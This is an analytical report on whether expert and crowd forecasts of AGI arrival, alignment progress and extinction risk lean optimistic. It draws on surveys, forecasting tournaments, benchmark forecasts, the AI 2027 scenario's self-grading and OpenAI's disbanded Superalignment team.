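# Are Expert Forecasts About AI Alignment Too Optimistic? Bias in Timelines and Estimates of Doom

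## What is being forecast, and what a biased forecast would look like

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act reliably as their developers and users intend. Today's methods include training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that researchers expect most such methods to work only over a limited range of capability. Forecasts of whether better methods will arrive in time come from surveys of AI researchers, estimates published by company staff and economists, and probabilities that thousands of people post on public forecasting sites. These forecasts affect how much governments and companies spend on safety and how fast they are willing to build, so forecasts that consistently err in one direction would skew those decisions too.

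### Three quantities

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do, but different groups define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models largely drafted this report, published by the research organisation RAND, under human direction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a stricter standard, "Exceptional AGI", meaning AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers use high-level machine intelligence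 (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The forecast date depends heavily on the target chosen. In the 2023 survey, as Sarma and colleagues report it, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two targets that a casual reader might take for the same thing.

A timeline is also more useful as a probability distribution than as a single year, which leaves out the uncertainty. In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, and the range shown beside it was March 2028 to October 2036.

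An *alignment timeline* is a forecast of when there will be methods that reliably make very capable AI act as its developers and users intend. This date is hard to pin down, partly because "reliably" is vague. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that there can be no decisive evidence about how hard alignment is until sufficiently capable systems exist. If that is right, the date could pass without anyone being able to confirm it, and a false claim to have reached it could go unrefuted for some time.

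The last quantity, *p(doom)*, is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Some people count only extinction, while others also count a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some estimates cover only the next decade or century, and some are conditional on AGI arriving. For example, the forecast on a Metaculus question about whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI stood at 1% among 168 forecasters. The question excludes disasters short of extinction and anything after year five, so that forecast does not contradict a p(doom) of 20% for the century.

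### Which date comes first

Much of the danger depends on whether developers learn to align powerful AI systems before those systems arrive. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a project building AGI keep forecasting whether it is on track to do this in time, so that it can halt development if it is not.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two timelines combine. Suppose a forecaster centres the alignment date on 2035 with a standard deviation of 6 years, and the AGI date on 2032 with a standard deviation of 4. Suppose also that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and that the dates are independent. Call the alignment date *A* and the AGI date *G*. Then:

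- the mean of *A* − *G* is 2035 − 2032 = 3 years;
- its standard deviation is √(6² + 4²) = √52, or about 7.2 years;
- alignment comes first when *A* − *G* is below zero, which is 3 / 7.2 ≈ 0.42 standard deviations under the mean, and a normal distribution has about 34% of its probability below that point.

Alignment has a 34% chance of coming first, even though its central date is three years later, because the uncertainty is much larger than the gap. This probability is sensitive to errors in the gap. If the forecaster was too optimistic about alignment and its central date should have been 2038, the probability falls to 20%. If both dates are three years too early, it stays at 34%.

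Getting from there to p(doom) takes two more judgements, since aligned AI could still end in disaster and unaligned AI might not:

p(doom) = P(alignment first) × P(doom if alignment first) + P(AGI first) × P(doom if AGI first)

With 5% and 40% (again invented) for the two conditional probabilities, p(doom) is 0.34 × 0.05 + 0.66 × 0.40, or about 28%. Moving the alignment date to 2038 raises it to 33%. Halving the 40% instead lowers it to 15%, so in this example the guess about what unaligned AGI would do matters more than a three-year delay in solving alignment.

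Real forecasts also show, though not cleanly, that p(doom) can't be read directly from the predicted dates for AGI and for solving alignment. In Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, 212 forecasters gave a median of 1% and a mean of 4.5% to a solution arriving before "weak" AGI ("control problem" is an older name for much of what people now call alignment). Metaculus users also gave a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. Taken at face value, these forecasts imply that weak AGI will almost certainly arrive before alignment is solved, and that humanity will almost certainly survive the five years after AGI. The forecasts don't contradict each other, since the two groups of forecasters may differ, weak AGI is a low bar, and "solved" sounds like a high one.

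The weakest assumption in the worked example is that the two dates are independent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems, for automated research or for deployment, so trouble with alignment may slow capability down. Better research tools could also bring both dates forward. If links of this kind give the two dates a correlation of 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the standard deviation of the gap shrinks to 5.3 years and the chance that alignment comes first drops from 34% to 29%. The chance drops because alignment is expected after AGI in this example, and a narrower spread makes a reversal of that order less likely. A policy of halting would raise the chance, because it delays AGI specifically in the cases where alignment is late, and if every developer obeyed it, alignment would always come first.

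Competition discourages any such policy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the probability that AGI is aligned as rising with the time a developer spends on safety before deployment, from near zero with no testing to near certainty with unlimited time. But a developer that waits risks losing the prize for being first. In this model, the alignment date depends partly on what developers decide, so forecasting it partly means forecasting how long developers will be willing to wait.

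The bell curves are also a simplification. Roughly a tenth of the probability in each falls on dates that had already passed by late 2026, and neither includes the possibility that the event never happens. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that no reliable method will ever be found has to scale the 34% down to 27%.

### What counts as optimistic

From here on, an optimistic forecast is one that errs towards the outcome that is better for humanity. Sarma and colleagues use the word differently, for forecasts that AI will advance quickly, when they write that optimistic forecasts drive funding and attract talent, and so may speed up development. A company founder's forecast of AGI in two years sounds optimistic to investors in that sense, but very pessimistic to someone who worries about alignment.

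| Quantity | Optimistic error | Pessimistic error |
|---|---|---|
| AI timeline | Puts dangerous capability later than it comes | Puts it sooner than it comes |
| Alignment timeline | Puts reliable methods sooner than they come | Puts them later than they come |
| p(doom) | Too low | Too high |

The first row is the debatable one. It treats later AGI as the better outcome because delay leaves more time for alignment, but someone counting on AGI to cure a disease may well disagree.

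The table also shows that one temperament can produce different kinds of error. Someone with great faith in technology will tend to put both dates too early, which is pessimistic in the first row and optimistic in the second. In the worked example, the two errors could cancel exactly. We therefore need to ask whether experts are too optimistic about each quantity separately, and then about the gap.

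### Four ways for forecasts to go wrong

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will happen. The *Brier score* measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

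Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and six of them happen. Each event that happened adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the total, and each one that did not adds 0.8² = 0.64. The average is the forecaster's Brier score, (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28, and lower is better. The forecaster would have done better by answering 50% every time, which gives 0.25 whatever happens, or 60% every time, which would have given 0.24.

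Squaring an error removes its sign, so it hides *directional error*, a consistent tendency to err in one direction. The average of the stated probability minus the outcome measures this tendency. For the forecaster above, it is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, which means they overestimate how likely events are. For dates, the equivalent is the average number of years early or late.

*Overconfidence* means giving probabilities too near 0 or 1, or ranges that are too narrow, and it has no inherent direction. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time is overconfident even if the misses fall evenly on both sides. Overconfidence can still look like a directional bias. In the two-date example, a forecaster who keeps the central dates but wrongly halves both standard deviations gets a 20% chance of alignment coming first, instead of 34%. Moving the alignment date by three years also gave 20%,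 so nobody could tell from the final number alone which had happened.

*Noise* is random variation, as when someone gives a p(doom) of 33% on Monday and 66% on Thursday without having learned anything in between. Averaging many forecasts reduces noise but not directional error.

Averaging forecasts is much less effective, however, when there is *dependence between forecasters*, meaning that their errors are correlated. Suppose 100 people each forecast a date with a typical error of 6 years. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the 100 is typically off by 0.6 years. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by about 3.3 years, roughly as much as the average of three independent forecasters. Dependence doesn't necessarily bias any individual's forecast, but it makes agreement weaker evidence than it looks. It also means a whole community can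 share a chance error, which is hard for outsiders to distinguish from a bias.

Sarma and colleagues warn of this, since forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives. Yet they also treat the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods may be independent, but the people who use them read much of the same material and watch the same product launches, so the agreement probably deserves less weight than Sarma and colleagues give it.

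Motivated reasoning is one obvious possible cause of bias in these forecasts. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes how wanting a particular conclusion affects which memories, rules and evidence people bring to a problem, while they go on believing that they are being objective. They reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable. There is so little hard evidence about when reliable alignment will be achieved that this requirement may not restrain forecasters much, whichever conclusion they want.

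### Why nobody has a track record yet

The clearest test for bias in expert forecasts would be to compare them with outcomes and see whether the errors lean in one direction. For AGI this is not yet possible. Both Metaculus questions on its arrival were still open in late October 2026, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's basic weaknesses. Forecasts that gave high odds to AGI by a year now past are a partial exception, since they can already be marked down. But AGI will arrive at most once, which makes bias hard to tell from chance. If it arrives in 2031, a forecaster whose median was 2040 may have been biased, or may have had a sensible distribution in which 2031 was one of the less likely early years. Asking a thousand forecasters about the same event does not solve this problem, especially if they share their errors.

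Forecasts of doom are even harder to check. If one person puts the risk at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, ten years without a disaster favour the lower estimate by only about 1.1 to 1, even though the estimates differ by a factor of ten. If the disaster is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. This also weakens the incentive to be honest on a public forecasting site, since someone who correctly gives extinction high odds can never be rewarded for it.

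The evidence on bias therefore has to be indirect. Some of it comes from smaller AI questions that have resolved, such as those *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* reviewed. Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on next year's test scores may not carry over to a vague question about the 2030s. Laboratory psychology can show that wishes distort judgement, but the participants were mostly judging things other than AI. The remaining evidence comes from whether forecasts change with the wording of a question, who answers it, or what the answerer stands to gain. If similar groups give medians decades apart for two wordings of the same question, at least one median must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the gap alone.

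## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

The field's founders made the earliest AI forecasts whose dates have passed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as saying this would take three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

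By the definitions above, these errors were pessimistic, even though Simon and Minsky were plainly hopeful. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous artificial intelligence predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh studied five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident. But famous predictions are a poor sample, because people remember bold failures better than dull forecasts that came roughly true.

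### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a larger sample of predictions, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected from literature going back to 1950. Of the 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability, or the median for a group of experts. If someone had forecast only a partial AI or only a superintelligent one, he used that date without correcting it. He also sorted the predictors into 62 experts, from AI research and related fields, and 33 non-experts, such as journalists and amateurs.

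Some expert predictions were fifty years apart, but 21 of the 62 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of writing. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala were testing the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. The cynical explanation is that predicting AI in twenty years makes forecasters' work sound important, yet nobody will prove them wrong during their current careers. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering weak evidence for the joke, which seems fair. They found the similarity between experts and non-experts more damning, since it suggests that both groups were guessing in the same way. With groups this small, though, a real difference of 15 percentage points in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

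Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory about wishful thinking. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, had proposed that AI experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that death, about 17% would have fallen in that range. The data therefore give Kelly's theory very little support, though wishful thinking could still bias forecasts in ways unrelated to the predictor's lifespan.

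Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their waiting times looked much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent predictors were making the old mistakes. All fifteen were too early, but until AGI arrives, a dated prediction can fail only by being too early. A 1990 prediction that AGI would come in 2090 may be sixty years too late, but it can't be scored as wrong yet. The long history of premature predictions therefore shows that many people were too early, but not that they were too early on average. The habit of predicting AGI in twenty years may even turn out to be accurate, since someone who did so in 2010 named 2030, the same year as Metaculus' current median.

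### Contests on test scores, 2021 to 2023

Forecasts of benchmark scores don't have this problem, because they can be checked on a fixed date and can turn out either too high or too low. A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and developers report how many their system gets right. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters were 60 to 70 people on a paid prediction platform called Hypermind, and they gave full probability distributions. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reviews the results to that point.

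In the first year, the forecasters did badly on two of the four benchmarks, where the results were above their 90% ranges. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, which collects multiple-choice exams from school to professional level, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They were close on a video recognition benchmark, where they expected 73.0% and the result was 75.3%. The fourth benchmark measured whether image classifiers still work when someone has altered the pictures to fool them. The forecasters expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%. This was the only benchmark on which AI fell short of the forecast, and the only one closely related to safety. If capability regularly beats forecasts while robustness falls short of them, people will be too hopeful about both when dangerous capabilities will arrive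 and when safety methods will be ready. But the evidence for the robustness half of this pattern is a single benchmark, where the result was about four points below the forecast and within the 90% range.

Lack of effort alone doesn't seem to explain the forecasters' errors. The prize money came to only about $20 per person per question, but Steinhardt also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly aggressive when he first saw them.

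The miss on MATH also depended on an accident of timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low.

Measuring the error in years avoids some of this. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected the MATH score to pass 50% in 2025. It passed 50% in 2022, so their four-year forecast was about three years too long. If Google had released Minerva a few months later, the error would still have been well over two years.

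Forecasts for the following year were better overall. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had published forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did a little better than he did, but Hypermind was again far too low on MMLU. People who had just watched forecasts fail could apparently correct for it within months, at least if they were paying attention, although two results are limited evidence.

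In 2022, Steinhardt believed that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did, but he based this on hallway conversations. Experts who gave numerical forecasts in a formal tournament that year did fairly well. He suggests this may be because experts who register forecasts are better than the rest, or because people think harder when a little money is at stake. Either way, considered numerical forecasts probably deserve more weight than offhand remarks, even when the remarks come from more famous researchers.

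### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, in which the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

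By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
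| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on every line of the table, and the superforecasters did so by more. Language models got better at most things at once, so the four underestimates are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones. Treating the outcomes as unrelated therefore greatly exaggerates the failure. It implies that all four had a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of happening by the superforecasters' numbers, and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

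The experts' lead over the superforecasters also needs to be interpreted with care. If the olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both far worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. On MATH, Steinhardt thinks the experts may have looked better simply because they had heard about Minerva, which appeared shortly before the first round of forecasts was due. He points out that in that round the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, a level that AI passed by mid-2023.

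Participants in the same tournament expected too much progress on the climate questions, so they were not simply slow to believe in new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

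In both AI and climate technology, domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did. They were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI but more wrong about climate technology. One possible explanation is that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to progress fast enough between 2022 and 2025 to favor optimistic forecasts. If so, the AI experts' better results are weaker evidence of insight than they appear to be. This is a guess based on only two fields, but anyone who uses this tournament to argue for trusting AI experts over generalists should have an answer to it.

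Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well because many of the questions asked about rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, and predicting little or no change works well for both. On AI test scores, however, the no-change rule must have done very badly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This was enough to beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for that is weak, but not enough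 to beat trend extrapolation.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on catastrophe to trust. Participants disagreed sharply about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and if the accurate forecasters had mostly been on one side, that would have been a reason to lean that way. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither side can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with it. Forecasting skill may still help in judging such risks. A score from 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero even when there is a real relationship.

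### What the expert panel expects now

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in successive waves. Most of its questions concern 2030 or later, so it has produced far more forecasts than results. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. They also found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the variation in the answers, so quoting only the median hides both.

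The panel may be underestimating AI, as the tournament's forecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark as low, and cites the institute's earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. A quarter of the superforecasters expect a score of at least 60% on that benchmark by 2030, so at least part of the panel will turn out to be badly wrong.

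Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI arrival date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists also raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040, compared with their answers from summer 2025. The increase may mean that their earlier estimates were too low, but it may also be a reasonable response to surprising news.

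### Forecasters who expected more

Most of the people in these studies thought AGI was decades away. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed a different group for forecasts of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey's 421 respondents as mostly junior and worried. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

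| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 62% | 82% | too low |
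| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |

These forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's, though they covered one year instead of two or three. Some benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low. The revenue forecast was the exception, since respondents were more bullish about AI than nearly anyone and still predicted only about half the actual total. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on outdated numbers for OpenAI, but Epoch AI calculates that the correct starting figure, combined with respondents' growth rates, would have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

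Respondents also underestimated one of the danger signs. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during the year, and OpenAI did. But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

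Other forecasters with short timelines have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research, and becomes superintelligent, over the course of 2027. In February 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's for each numerical prediction, and estimated that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

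The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the takeoff begins in December 2027 and ends in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The group also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the whole takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% is a softer number than it looks. It averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, and the group did not want those to dominate. The separate results vary a lot:

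- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified reaching 85% by mid-2025, and the best system scored 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a valuation of $500 billion four months late.
- The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's own model. Compared with the curve that the group had actually published, which contained an error, the pace was 0.66.
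- The speed-up that AI gives to AI research came out far behind schedule, mainly because the group decided that it had overestimated the speed-up at the *starting* point.

That last item has caused some argument. Replying to a critic on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's creators said that the low score reflected a change of mind about the size of the speed-up more than about how fast it was growing. According to AI Futures Project, the original estimate came before a controlled experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Misjudging the starting level is still a forecasting error, and it matters to anyone extrapolating from that level. But the low score doesn't mean that AI's usefulness grew very slowly.

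The scenario also may not have been a forecast in the ordinary sense. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's creators, explains that its dates matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By the time of publication, the scenario's dates were earlier than the team's medians. The team therefore already expected some of the shortfall, and only the rest is evidence that they lean towards early dates.

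Cruder predictions of very fast progress did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year (rated mostly false) and an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. People record claims like these because they are extreme, as with the famous predictions of the 1960s, so they are weak evidence of how often people with short timelines are wrong.

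Events in 2026 have made the forecasters who expected fast progress look better. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third of 421 in the AI Digest survey, published predictions for the year in mid-January. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her forecast for the length of software task that AI can do already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. The AI Futures Project, which had moved its dates later during 2025, moved them slightly earlier again in its August update. In November 2026 it published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That update is a forecast rather than a result, but it now looks premature to conclude from 2025 alone that these forecasters expected progress to be too fast.

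### From test scores to AGI dates

Since 2021, the more common error in forecasts of a few years or less has been the optimistic one of expecting too little of AI. There are several reasons to be careful about concluding from this that experts who put AGI around 2050 are also too late.

Benchmark forecasts have a built-in asymmetry, which runs the opposite way from the one in predictions of AGI. A record score can't go down, so when the MATH record stood at 6.9% and forecasters expected 12.7%, they could have been at most about 6 points too high but up to 87 points too low. Question writers like to pick benchmarks on which AI still does badly, so the largest misses will nearly all be underestimates, even if forecasters have no bias. This doesn't explain why the tournament's participants were too low on all four questions, but it does make the size of the misses a poor guide to the size of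 any bias. Scores near the maximum leave little to forecast, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

A more basic difficulty is that people who agree about benchmarks can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who argues for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how strongly a high benchmark score indicates that AI is close to doing real work. RE-Bench, for instance, sets tidy research tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running in parallel. Someone who thinks this gap is wide can keep roughly the same AGI date even if AI reaches high scores on every benchmark earlier than expected. In the AI Digest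 survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were very slightly more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not significant.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind" from progress by "insight". Grind is hard work and money, and people can forecast it reasonably well by extending a trend. Insight means a new idea, and nobody has a good method for predicting when one will arrive. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 extrapolates the trend in test scores and predicts AGI in 2047, 21 years away. If the trend runs twice as fast as expected, AGI should come in about ten and a half years, around 2037. If it runs at 65% of the expected speed, the wait becomes 32 years. But if the forecaster chose 2047 because they think AI needs one more major idea, neither calculation applies, and their past errors about MATH scores have no obvious bearing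 on the date.

The revenue figures are harder to dismiss in this way, because customers don't pay AI companies to solve tidy test problems. The companies' revenue was nearly twice what even the enthusiasts had forecast, which is probably the best evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI's usefulness as well as its test scores. But it falls far short of showing that AI can do most jobs, since a product can earn billions by helping people with a small part of their work.

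Direct evidence about AGI dates will first come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. Even a clear answer will test only the early end of their timelines, since a forecaster whose median date for AGI was 2050 would also have expected "no".

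## Forecasts of when alignment will be solved

Few people have put a date on solving alignment, and the best-known date was a goal rather than a forecast. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problem and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, run it on a huge scale, and use it to work out how to align its smarter successors.

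### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious, said that success was not guaranteed, and gave no probability of meeting it. In an interview later that month, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said they had picked four years because it was ambitious, felt achievable, and would still produce something useful if AI advanced very fast. Because of that last reason, the deadline depended on when OpenAI thought it might need alignment as well as on how long the research would take.

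In the interview, Leike gave an 85% chance, with no deadline, that some version of the team's plan would succeed at aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the team's chances at 15%, and Leike replied that the market was about success within four years, which could be much harder. The two numbers could both be right. If so, and if the plan succeeds, the chance that it does so within four years is about 18% (15 out of 85). But a listener could easily have mistaken Leike's 85% for a forecast of success within four years.

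Leike wanted the team to know after two years which techniques could align an automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building one after three. The final year was for using it to work on aligning superintelligence. If AI turned out to be too weak to help with the research, the project would take longer, but he said the problem would then also be less urgent.

OpenAI ended the project long before any of these dates. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in May 2024 that the company had disbanded the team of about 25 people after both its leaders resigned. Half a dozen sources told him that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not respond to his requests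 for comment.

OpenAI withdrew the plan after ten months, so it's wrong to count it as a four-year forecast that failed. The episode is very little evidence of whether 25 people with the promised computing power could have solved the problem by mid-2027. But anyone predicting when alignment will be solved has to allow for resignations, reorganisations and broken promises like these, which can delay a solution as much as a hard technical problem can.

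### What Metaculus users expect

In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, 218 forecasters gave a 1% chance, as of early June 2026, that the company would announce success by 30 June 2027. The forecast is only about an announcement, and OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work, or somebody else could find one that does. If the deadline passes without an announcement, we won't learn much about the forecast's accuracy, since a forecaster who said 10% would also have expected none.

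In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that the control problem would be solved before weak AGI. Metaculus' essay *AI safety and timelines*, from April 2022, gives 10% for what appears to be the same question.

Forecasters may have become more pessimistic without concluding that alignment is harder. In April 2022, according to the same essay, the median Metaculus date for the first AGI was 2037, and by late October 2026 it was November 2030. In the two-date example from the start of this report, moving the AGI date from 2037 to 2031 cuts the chance that alignment comes first from 61% to 29%, even if the alignment date doesn't change. The Metaculus probability is a poor substitute for an alignment timeline because it also depends on when people expect AGI.

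### The planning fallacy

If researchers do commit to a date for solving alignment, the *planning fallacy* is a reason to expect that date to be too early. This is the well-known tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than similar projects have. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students who were writing a thesis when they would finish it. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took an average of 55.5 days, about a week longer than their worst-case estimate.

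In other experiments, Buehler and his colleagues had people think aloud while predicting. The participants talked mostly about the steps they planned to take, and seldom about how long similar tasks had taken them before. A plan usually leaves out illness, broken equipment and other people's delays, because nobody knows in advance which of these will happen. When the researchers told participants to relate their past experience to the prediction, the bias disappeared. Reference-class forecasting, a remedy discussed later, uses the same idea.

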